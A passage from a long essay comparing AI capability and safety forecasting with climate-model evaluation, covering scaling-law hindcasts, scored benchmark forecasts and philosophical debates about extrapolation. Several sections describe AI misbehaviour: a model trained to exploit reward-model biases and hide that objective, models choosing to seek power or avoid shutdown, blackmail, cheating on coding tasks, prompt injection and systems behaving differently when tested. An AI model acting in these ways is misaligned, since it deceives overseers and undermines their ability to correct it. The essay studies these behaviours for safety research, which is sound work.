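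Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. Those grades deserve less weight, because they graded themselves and worded some predictions loosely, such as that AI agents would "struggle to get widespread usage". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) has a better grading method. It grades eight predictions from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. Three were on track, one was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

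A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that AI 2027's claims about whether its AI systems are aligned cannot be graded until something goes badly wrong, whereas its predictions about benchmark scores and revenue can be checked. Aligned systems are ones that reliably pursue what their developers intend.

### Forecasts that share their data

Forecasts that agree would be more convincing if they came from separate evidence. Respondents to an AI Digest survey, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. AI 2027 was also too high on the benchmark and too low on revenue, so averaging it with the survey would not have cancelled the errors.

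Many forecasts also draw on the same few sources. Crox took his growth rates from Epoch and part of his evidence on automation from METR. The AI Futures Project built its later model around METR's time horizon. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Both gave the new version of METR's series as one reason. Anyone else relying on that series would have had the same reason to move, so their agreement would have added almost no independent evidence. By the formula for the effective number of models, 20 forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to little more than one independent forecast.

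The AI Futures Project began to broaden its evidence in its August 2026 update, which adds two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up developers' work and one based on revenue. The forecast dates moved slightly earlier, and the authors became somewhat more confident. A flaw in METR's tasks would not affect revenue figures, so agreement between these methods is stronger evidence than agreement between two curves fitted to METR's data. The methods could still share a mistake about the level of speed-up or revenue at which coding would be automated, because nobody has yet observed that point.

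Forecasters could test the trends now by fitting each method to data from before 2024, forecasting the next two years, and publishing the errors beside those of a steady trend. Because they already know what happened, they would have to choose each method before seeing its results, and the test would be most convincing if someone else ran it. It would show which method best predicted the growth in time horizons or revenue, but not which threshold to use.

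## Predicting later AI systems from measurements on present ones

A forecast of when AI will automate coding is little help in predicting how the system that does it will behave. To predict that, researchers have to measure present systems and look for something that carries over to later ones. They have fitted relations across many models, extrapolated from small tests to mass use, and run experiments whose answers they already knew.

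### Predicting hard tasks from easy ones

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for relations across language models that resemble emergent constraints, though they do not make the comparison with climate science themselves. They present their method as an extension of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it.

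They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, so the team could reduce each model's results to three numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models. The first number is roughly a weighted average of all the tests and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The three together account for about 97%.

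The team then fitted an S-shaped curve from these three numbers to the score on a harder task:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃

If z rises from −4 to 4 in steps of 2, the score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The score seems to leap in the middle, but z rises in a straight line, which someone could extend after working out z for the first few models. Ruan and colleagues used this method to predict several abilities that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because they seemed to appear abruptly in large models.

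The researchers tested the curves by fitting them to the 47 models trained with no more computing power than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicting the performance of the other 30. For tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, the predictions were much more accurate than those based on training compute alone. In a separate test on AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the researchers predicted GPT-4's performance from that of weaker models. They published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the largest version of Llama 3.1. The curves still predicted performance accurately, which is the best evidence in the study because nobody could have adjusted them to suit models that had not come out.

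It covers only four months, however, and the method works only after a new model exists and has taken the standard tests. The 77 models are also not fully independent evidence, because some families build on others, as CodeLlama does on Llama 2. The team predicted only abilities, and a model's willingness to deceive its users may not follow the same three numbers.

### Forecasts for January 2026, scored

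Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods for forecasting the capabilities of models that did not yet exist. Each method started from either training compute or release date and predicted a benchmark score, directly or through one of two measures of general ability. These measures were PC-1, the first of the numbers described above, and Elo, a rating based on users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers.

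They tested the methods with a hindcast. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for the best models of each period, on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1.

| Measure of general ability | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
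|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date probably did well because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. For their forecasts, the team chose the runner-up, release date with Elo, because nearly every leading model has a public Elo rating.

They forecast January 2026 scores on the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) and RE-Bench (where a human expert scores 1). They made separate forecasts for a simple agent, with a few basic tools and no special preparation for the benchmark, and for the best agents on public leaderboards.

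These forecasts can now be scored. Epoch AI gives results for the end of 2025 on all three benchmarks. For the simple agent, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports a run in which the benchmark's developers gave every model the same minimal agent and prompt. The skill score compares each forecast with an assumption of no change since early 2025.

| Benchmark | Early 2025 | Forecast | Outcome | Skill |
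|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents | 62% | 87% | 81% | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple agent | 33% | 54% | 77% | 0.48 |
| Cybench, best agents | 35% | 66% | 82% | 0.66 |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.23 |

All four forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change, but three were too low. Even the tenth-best model in the February run scored 70%, well above the 54% forecast for the best model. The first skill score is also too favorable, because OpenAI had already announced a score of 71.7% for o3 when Pimpale's team published. With that result as the baseline, the skill score falls to 0.34. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks.

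The team's dates for reaching a fixed score were too late in much the same way:

- **Best agents at 90% on SWE-bench Verified:** they expected this around March 2026. An unofficial leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), lists a model at 93.9% by April, so this forecast was close.
- **A simple agent at 90%:** they expected this in January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard has a model at 97% with a minimal agent on 1 September 2026, at least 16 months early.
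- **Best agents at 90% on Cybench:** their 95% range ran from April 2026 to April 2029. According to *Section 3*, a set of notes on an Anthropic safety document, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in a 35-task subset. That model was out by February 2026, so if the notes are right, the outcome fell before the whole range.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious. They had fitted their curves almost entirely to models that improved through more and better initial training, and their method did not account for developers starting to train models to reason at length before answering.

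The errors could have come from either half of the method. General ability may have grown faster than expected, or a given level of ability may have produced higher benchmark scores than before. Someone could distinguish the two by putting the 2025 models' actual Elo ratings into the original curves, just as Hausfather and colleagues put the actual forcing into old warming projections. The result would need careful interpretation, because an Elo rating only measures a model relative to the others in the pool.

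The hindcast gave little indication that errors would be this large. The chosen method's typical error in the hindcast was 9.5 percentage points, but the three forecasts for SWE-bench and Cybench missed by 6, 23 and 16 points. Some of the hindcast's test periods lasted only two months, while the real forecasts were for about a year ahead. Respondents to the AI Digest survey did no better on SWE-bench or Cybench (their median for Cybench was 62%), but their median of 1.1 for RE-Bench was almost exactly right.

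The measurements can change too. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools and limits in its version of *SWE-bench Verified*, and scores rose significantly. Epoch re-ran the key models and now shows only the new results by default. Anyone who combined the old and new scores into one trend would mistake the effect of the upgrade for progress in the models.

### Relations that changed direction

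A forecast can get the size of a change wrong and still be useful. The error is more serious when the relationship the forecast relies on reverses, as has happened with language models.

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse, and its organisers identified eleven. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) extended the test to models trained with five times as much computing power. As models grew, performance fell and then rose again on six of the tasks and improved on one. On the other four, larger models still did worse. The suggested explanation for the fall and rise is that these tasks contain an easier, misleading task. Medium-sized models are good enough to do it, and only the largest can ignore it.

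*Inverse Scaling* (2023), the contest organisers' account, reports that after this recovery the largest models still scored below the smallest on some of these tasks.

It also describes a reversal in the more worrying direction, on a task that tested prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a text that the model is only supposed to process. As models got larger, they first became better at resisting these instructions, then worse. A safety team with access only to the smaller models would have seen steady improvement and could reasonably have expected it to continue.

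*Emergent inabilities?* (2023) concludes that a type of model that does well on a test at one size may do surprisingly badly at a larger size, even on well-established tests. On TruthfulQA, for instance, larger models were more likely to repeat popular misconceptions.

Newer work still finds reversals, in which small models outperform large ones, although a high average score can hide them. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compares small and large models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. The small models did better on 115 of them, or 7.7%, averaging 66% accuracy against 42% for the large ones. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the problems were chosen for showing it and some would have shown it by chance. Testing new models on the same 115 problems would give a fairer estimate.

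These cases resemble the emergent constraints that failed in CMIP6, but with language models a relation may reverse without a new formula, because the models have grown large enough to do something new. When researchers know the mechanism, such as the misleading task, they at least know where to look for the turning point.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Developers typically test a model's safety on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may send it billions a day. A behavior that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in testing but will almost certainly occur in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such behaviors from a small test.

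A model can answer the same query differently each time, so their method measures the probability that a query produces a harmful answer, rather than only whether it did. A query that the model refuses in every trial may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. The larger the set of queries, the higher the largest of these probabilities is likely to be.

Extreme value theory describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the size of the sample. Under the version that Jones and colleagues use:

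−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Only one query in n has a probability above Q(n). The team estimates C and k from the ten most dangerous queries in the test, then calculates Q for a much larger n.

As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the most dangerous has a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tenth most dangerous has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. One query in 1,000 therefore reaches 10⁻⁴, and one in 100 reaches 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in n. The formula assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third:

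| Queries | Exponent | Highest expected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 1 in 15 |

A model can also be unsafe in use even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

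To test the method, the team generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to extract instructions for making it. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the highest probability they found. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes far less computing than sampling many answers.

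The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard distribution to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones. Forecasts that are too low give developers false reassurance.

The misses could be very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, even if every forecast in the 72% was off by a full factor of ten. So a developer can't treat "usually within a factor of ten" as a limit on how wrong a forecast can be.

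Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned behaviour. They gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a health or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice under any instructions were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not. The researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect how it behaves in more open-ended situations.

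The nearest climate parallel, which Jones and colleagues do not draw, is estimating the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels. Engineers do this with the same branch of statistics as the language model forecasts use, and their estimate holds only if the river keeps behaving as it did. The language model forecasts likewise assume that later queries resemble the tested ones. But attackers change their approach when one fails, and people find new uses for a model as it improves.

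The team also tested increases of at most a factor of a thousand. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only a little more extrapolation, but their forecasts in a related experiment tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew with the length of the extrapolation.

All these forecasts concern the model that the team tested. A new model needs a new test, so the method cannot predict how dangerous the next generation will be. Researchers could check whether the method stays accurate on new models by applying the unchanged procedure to each one before release and comparing the forecast with the failures that occur in use.

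### Looking for an objective that researchers planted

Some safety methods are hard to test because nobody knows the right answer. If auditors find no hidden objective in a model, they may have missed one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with a training method intended to stop models from exploiting flaws that their overseers wouldn't notice. The method is most useful where nobody would notice a problem, so evidence that it works is hard to collect.

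Researchers can get around this by building a known answer into the model. The same work describes a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which one team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during training. The team also trained the model to keep this objective hidden. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then tried to discover it by questioning the model, examining its internal workings and searching its training data.

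Several teams found the objective and the particular biases the model was exploiting. Their success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

The study resembles a perfect-model experiment in climate science, although *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* presents it as a stress test of auditing and does not make this comparison. As in climate science, the failure may be more informative than the successes. An outside auditor or regulator without access to training data is in much the same position as the team that failed, and that team failed even though the model certainly contained something to find.

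The successes are harder to extend to other models. The hidden objective came from training that people had designed, which left traces in the data. An objective that arose unintentionally might have no such obvious source. Having several teams examine one model also does not count as several independent tests, since they all faced the same objective and traces.

To estimate how often a method would miss a hidden objective, researchers would need many planted models. If a method succeeds on all n of them, the highest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

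1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

This is 26% for 10 models, about 10% for 30, and 1% for 300. Even then, the figure applies only to objectives like the planted ones, in models like those tested.

A version that spans generations of models would be more informative. Auditors would settle their procedure on older models, then apply it to newer models in which someone else had planted different objectives. They would have to keep the procedure the same throughout, because if they improved it after each failure, the results would also reflect better auditing. If the share of planted objectives they found fell with each generation, developers would have reason to expect worse results on the next.

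### Weak teachers and strong students

Another experiment with a known answer concerns supervision. People may one day have to train systems that are better than they are at the task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues studied a version of this problem that researchers can test now. A weak model replaces the human supervisor, and a stronger model learns from the weak model's answers, including its mistakes. "Weak-to-strong generalisation" means that the strong model becomes more accurate than its teacher.

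The researchers have the correct answers, so they can measure how much the student gains. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time. The strong student is right 72% of the time after learning from the teacher, and would be right 80% of the time if it had learned from correct answers. The student has then closed 60% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and its own full ability (12 of 20 percentage points).

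*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) examines this effect in theory and in experiments. In classification tasks, the main limits come from the weak teacher and from how the strong student trains. The teacher must be accurate on new cases, and its confidence must match how often it is right. The student must not train for too long, or it will learn to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

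Both conditions are hard to meet in the situation the experiment is meant to represent. People would be supervising a system on problems where their own judgement was unreliable, so they might be poor teachers. They would also lack the correct answers that let researchers see when more training starts to do harm. Longer training harmed Subel and Zanna's ocean emulators in a similarly hidden way.

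A second theoretical result is more encouraging. For tasks in which a model predicts probabilities, researchers can prove that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Supervisors can measure this disagreement without knowing the correct answers, but they would still need a reason to think the assumptions hold for a system much stronger than any on which researchers have checked them.

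A hindcast could test whether the gains persist. Researchers would fix the training method, including the rule for when to stop, on pairs of older models, and predict how much of the gap a newer student would close. They would then widen the gap between teacher and student to see where the prediction fails. The comparison with perfect-model experiments is again an outside one, and the same warning applies. A weak model may make different mistakes from a person, so a student that learns to ignore the model's mistakes may still copy the person's.

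### A hindcast across model generations

Researchers could test all these methods the same way, by freezing each method on older models, predicting the newer ones and publishing every miss. Of the studies above, the one by Ruan and colleagues comes closest, because the team published its curves in advance and reported how well they fitted later models. The team predicted abilities, though, and testing safety claims would require predicting behaviour such as obeying planted instructions or choosing to avoid shutdown.

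Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predictable artificial intelligence* that researchers should treat this kind of forecasting as its own field. They define predictability as how well people can anticipate indicators, such as performance and safety, of present and future systems. They concentrate on predicting when a particular system will fail because they expect this to bring more immediate benefits than forecasting the whole field years ahead.

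A hindcast of a safety method could borrow its design from another experiment by Ruan and colleagues. They asked whether prompting a model to reason step by step would still help as models improved. They fitted one curve to weaker models' scores with the technique and another to their scores without it, and the gap between the two curves predicted the benefit for stronger models. Safety researchers could do the same with the rate of some harmful behaviour:

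1. Measure the rate in models released before a cut-off date, such as the end of 2024, with and without the safety method.
2. Fit the two curves and archive them, together with the code, the test questions and a range for each forecast.
3. Run the same tests on every later model, with the same tools and the same limits.
4. Score each forecast against the assumption that nothing changes, and publish all the results.

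This does not necessarily require many models. Ruan and colleagues found that they could predict the effect of such techniques about as well from 12 well-chosen models as from the full set of 47. But researchers need continued access to the older models, which developers often withdraw.

Comparing a forecast with an assumption of no change is important here because safety trends can reverse. On prompt injection, a forecast that extended the improvement among the smaller models would have been less accurate than one that assumed no change.

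Researchers could also forecast individual cases. Zhou and colleagues describe the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, but chance limits how low they can go. If a model misbehaves at random in 30% of runs, the best possible forecast is 0.3 every time, which scores 0.21. Forecasting that it will never misbehave scores 0.30.

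As is usual with hindcasts, people who design one for AI models that are already public know roughly what happened, so they may unintentionally choose a behaviour or cut-off date that suits their method. Forecasts registered before a model's release avoid this problem, and with several major releases a year, the first results would arrive within months.

Developers can also undermine the test by training new models on its questions. The measured rate would then fall even if the models behaved no better elsewhere, much as a climate model's match with observed warming is weaker evidence if the model was tuned to that warming. Keeping some questions private would help, although a system that recognises tests could still behave differently in them. The researchers would also need to report the accuracy of their forecasts for each behaviour separately, since a method could be accurate on average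 even if it had stopped working for the most dangerous behaviour.

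## Whether the climate precedent holds for claims about AI

Developing a method on older AI models and testing it unchanged on newer ones would show how well it has generalized so far, but would not settle whether it will work on the next, more capable system. Climate scientists have the same difficulty with forecasts for 2100, and they and philosophers of science have argued for two decades about how strongly a good track record supports those forecasts.

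### When past success supports an untested forecast

In *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (2007), Stainforth, Allen and colleagues gave one of the most sceptical answers. They accepted that people are warming the planet but questioned the use of complex climate models to predict conditions decades ahead.

Their main objection is that a projection to 2100 is an extrapolation, so modellers cannot check and correct it as weather forecasters do with their forecasts. Modellers also replace each model long before the date it projects to. Records of past climates cannot provide an independent test, because modellers used them to develop the model. Even if a system gave reliable probabilities for the twentieth century, that would not show that it was reliable for the twenty-first.

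On this view, if a model cannot reproduce some feature of today's climate, scientists have good reason to distrust its projections of that feature, but success gives them only limited confidence in those projections.

Stainforth and colleagues therefore reject weighting models by how well they match observations. A model whose average is five standard errors from the observed value would get more weight than one seven away, although both are clearly wrong. They also deny that the share of model versions giving some result is the probability of that result. Modellers can describe the ice in a cloud by how fast it falls or by the inverse, how long it stays up. Suppose the fall speed lies between 0.5 and 2 in some unit. Two-thirds of the model versions have a speed above 1 if modellers sample speeds evenly, but only one-third do if they sample the inverse evenly.

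Forecasters of AI progress face the same choice when they run thousands of simulations with uncertain growth rates. A doubling time of 3 to 12 months is the same range as one to four doublings a year. The chance of a doubling time under six months is one-third if every doubling time in that range is equally likely, but two-thirds if every number of doublings per year is equally likely. The simulated probability of an early date therefore depends partly on which of these assumptions the forecaster makes.

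Stainforth and colleagues would report the range of model results without assigning probabilities. In 408 versions of one model, doubling carbon dioxide changed winter rainfall around the Mediterranean by −28% to +20%. The experiment explored only some of the ways a model can be wrong, so they treat this range as the minimum uncertainty a planner should assume. Confidence in a forecast can increase when the model simulates the relevant process well, when models built on very different assumptions agree, and when physical understanding supports the result. Forecasts of global temperature meet these standards best, because simple calculations of the planet's energy balance give similar answers.

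Later evidence supports part of their case. The 17 old projections predicted global temperature with useful skill, and the years since 2015 have reduced the problem of models going out of use before anyone can check them. But the models' failures with European summers and the tropical Pacific are largely what a reader of the 2007 paper would have expected.

Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that scientists should judge a climate model by its adequacy for a particular purpose. By that standard, the same model may deserve trust when it projects global temperature but not when it projects Mediterranean rain. Likewise, a curve that has predicted AI benchmark scores well may be adequate for predicting next year's scores but useless for predicting whether the same systems will deceive their users.

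Christoph Baumberger, Reto Knutti and Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn argued in 2017 that confidence in a projection should rest on a combination of the model's fit with observations, the robustness of the result across models, and background knowledge of the processes involved. None of these is enough alone, because tuning can produce a good fit and models can agree because they share errors. Background knowledge gives scientists a reason to expect that the processes behind a good fit will still operate in a warmer world.

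Suppose a training method stops deception in every AI system researchers have tried it on. The claim that the method works then fits the evidence well. If the systems come from several companies, the result is also fairly robust, although the companies may use similar data and designs. The hardest part is explaining why the method works in enough detail to identify the conditions under which it would fail.

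### Small errors in a model's equations

Roman Frigg and colleagues argued in 2014 that even a good understanding may not be enough, because a model with almost the right equations can still give badly wrong long-range forecasts. A formula often used to illustrate chaos shows the problem:

next value = 4 × value × (1 − value)

Suppose nature follows this formula, but a modeller uses 3.99 instead of 4. Both start from exactly 0.3.

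| Step | Nature (4) | Model (3.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

The model looks excellent for three steps but is useless by the eighth. The error is in the formula, so measuring the starting value more accurately would not help. Weather forecasters account for uncertainty in the starting state by running many forecasts and reporting probabilities, but Frigg and colleagues argued that an error in the equations can make those probabilities misleading too.

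Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied that such demonstrations do not settle whether climate projections are good enough for their uses. Someone would have to show that the error grows quickly for the quantity being projected, over the period that matters. For global temperature this seems unlikely, because a warmer planet loses more heat to space, which pulls the temperature back towards balance. The formula above includes no such effect. This effect constrains local rainfall in a particular decade less, so the warning applies more strongly to the detailed regional projections that planners ask for.

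Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research can lack any such restoring force. In an invented example, AI ability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its current level raised to some power. If the power is exactly 1, growth is exponential. The table shows what happens if the power is slightly lower or higher.

| Time | Power of 0.9 | Power of 1 | Power of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
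| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

At time 1 the highest value is only about 11% above the lowest, and nobody measures AI ability that precisely. A forecaster could choose the wrong power, match all the data so far, and still be wrong by orders of magnitude later. Unlike the errors in the chaotic formula, this error grows steadily in one direction, so frequent measurements would reveal it while it was still fairly small. This is a reason to update such forecasts often and to distrust their long-range values.

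A model can also leave something out, which Stainforth and colleagues call model inadequacy. They compare it to a Spanish driver visiting South Africa who may expect different speed limits but not realize that people there drive on the left. Allowing for a wider range of speed limits would not prevent a crash. The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues for January 2026 similarly did not account for AI models trained to reason at length.

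### Laws and trends

Forecasters extrapolate in both fields, so AI may only be a harder case of the same problem. In a debate about longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future, Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that climate change and AI safety "differ in degree but not in kind". Nobody has observed human-level AI or six degrees of global warming. But people have already seen some warming, and they have seen AI systems fail because of badly specified rewards or biased data. The harm from warming by 2100 will also depend on technology, wars and politics, which no climate model predicts.

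Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, replied that climate and AI forecasts do differ in kind. He argued that AI forecasters rely on trends, which stop, rather than on physical laws like those used in climate science, which hold everywhere and always. For example, extrapolating from a child who grows a foot a year would wrongly predict a height of fifty feet at age fifty.

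Masrani's reply draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict the course of history because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Masrani illustrates this with an example from Alasdair MacIntyre, in which someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel has to explain what a wheel is, and so invents it.

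Daniel and Masrani even cite the same failed forecasts, *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*, two books that predicted disaster from rising population and consumption. Daniel attributes the failures to planning around only the parts of the future that seemed predictable, while Masrani attributes them to mistaking trends for laws. Masrani's explanation seems closer to the truth about *The Population Bomb*, whose forecast of famines in the 1970s assumed that population would keep growing exponentially while technology did not advance.

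Masrani's distinction fits part of a climate projection well. From the physics of radiation, scientists can calculate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. The water vapour feedback, which researchers checked after the Pinatubo eruption, raises this to 1.2 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 2.0°C. Clouds, snow and other feedbacks supply the rest:

if they add 0.12 per degree: ECS = 1.2 ÷ (1 − 0.4 − 0.12) = 2.5°C

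if they add 0.30 per degree: ECS = 1.2 ÷ (1 − 0.4 − 0.30) = 4.0°C

These are the two ends of the IPCC's likely range for equilibrium climate sensitivity. By this rough calculation, well-established physics accounts for about 2°C of warming, and the difference between a moderate and a severe outcome comes mostly from processes that modellers represent with fitted formulas. Those formulas may not hold in a warmer world, just as a trend may not continue when conditions change.

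Masrani accepts part of this in an appendix based on Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*. He regards only modest climate findings as secure, namely that the greenhouse effect exists and that more greenhouse gas will warm the planet. He cites a 2008 survey in which 94% of climate scientists agreed that the climate was changing, but only 19% thought models did a good job of projecting sea level fifty years ahead. He then calls projections over eighty or a hundred years basically meaningless. That is too strong for global temperature, given how well the old projections have done, although even the longest has been checked against only 40 years of observations.

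Popper's argument also allows for conditional predictions, in which certain developments follow if certain conditions hold. Climate projections have this form, so scientists can judge a model's physics separately from its assumed emissions, as RealClimate notes. An AI forecast can also be conditional, for example on how much effective compute developers use. The forecaster then doesn't have to predict investment decisions, but still has to know what a given amount of effective compute will produce. Researchers call some of the fitted relations between compute and results "scaling laws", but they are not laws in Masrani's sense, because nothing guarantees that they hold at every scale.

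Climate modellers have an advantage because their fitted formulas operate within a framework of physical laws. ClimateBench v2, by Watson-Parris and colleagues, begins with an entry test of whether a model conserves energy and responds sensibly to basic changes in forcing. The team treats strict adherence to physical laws as the main substitute for checking a projection for 2050, which nobody can do in time. A machine-learning model that created heat from nothing would fail the entry test, however well it matched the past decade. AI researchers have no equivalent test for claims about a future system's abilities or motives. Limits on electricity and chips can rule out some forecasts of computing power, but they don't determine what a system will do with that power.

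Climate and AI forecasts therefore differ in kind where physical laws apply, and in degree where both depend on fitted relations. How much this matters depends on the length of the forecast. Masrani objects only to extending trends arbitrarily far, so his argument has little force against a forecast of next year's AI systems. It is a serious objection to a forecast that spans several changes in how developers build them. Safety methods face the same problem as the Stone Age prophet, because developers can't test them on designs that nobody has thought of yet.

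### Predicting an end state without the path

Some people who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe say they can predict the outcome but not the events leading up to it. Climate science came up in a 2024 debate about this position on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's leading figures, had claimed that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Matthew Barnett called this claim a cop-out that reversed the usual pattern in forecasting.

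One reader answered that the pattern is normal, since scientists can predict the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months ahead. Barnett replied that this compares an average with a single event, and that Yudkowsky's claim is more like saying that the climate of 2040 is harder to predict than the climate of 2100. Another commenter added that projections for 2100 almost always include projections for 2040 and 2070, and that a projection without them would be suspicious. A theory that predicts a distant outcome should also predict some of what happens along the way, though not necessarily all of it.

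Barnett and this commenter are right about climate. Modellers calculate the temperature in 2100 by simulating the years leading up to it, so scientists could score projections from the 1970s and 1980s without waiting for their final year.

Other examples in the thread support Yudkowsky's side better. They show that when an event is nearly certain but its date is not, the eventual outcome is easier to predict than the situation along the way. One reader described a radioactive atom with a half-life of a minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it hasn't after an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. The same reader pointed to a projection that the Gulf Stream will probably collapse before 2095, with a median date of 2050. Someone who accepted it would be surer about the state of the current in 2100 than in 2040.

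These examples work because scientists have independent reasons to expect the event. Physicists learned the half-life by watching large numbers of similar atoms, half of which decay in the first minute and half of the remainder in the second. They can't predict when a single atom will decay, but the theory lets them predict very precisely how much of a large sample will have decayed at intermediate times. Barnett made a related point about chemical reactions, where chemists have strong evidence that the ingredients will settle into a known final state. He had seen no comparable argument that advanced AI leads to one particular outcome however people develop it, let alone one in which everyone dies.

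Another commenter applied Bayesian reasoning to MIRI's growing confidence. If an observation would raise someone's confidence in a theory, its absence must lower it, because the possible later confidences, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the present one. Suppose someone is 50% confident, and an observation with a 40% chance of occurring would raise this to 80%. Without that observation, their confidence must fall to 30%, since 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50. So if MIRI's staff had grown more confident because of observations, other possible observations would have lowered their confidence, and they ought to be able to name some. A reader objected that a mathematician can learn by thinking, without observing anything. The commenter accepted this and limited the point to confidence based on evidence.

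Barnett returned to the subject a year later with two co-founders of Mechanize, an AI company. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". Their company has an interest in the answer because, by their own account, critics tell them their work will destroy the world.

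Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing systems, including a model that resorted to blackmail, one that cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that became antisemitic. They interpret these cases as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues think the cases fit human-like drives better, since people also blackmail and cheat. One commenter on the essay thought the distinction didn't matter, because a person with superhuman abilities and selfish aims would be dangerous too.

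In the 2024 thread, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, argued that a theory is unfalsifiable only in comparison with another that makes the same predictions, in which case both are equally unfalsifiable. Someone who rejects a theory as unfalsifiable is therefore relying on their prior judgement, and should say so.

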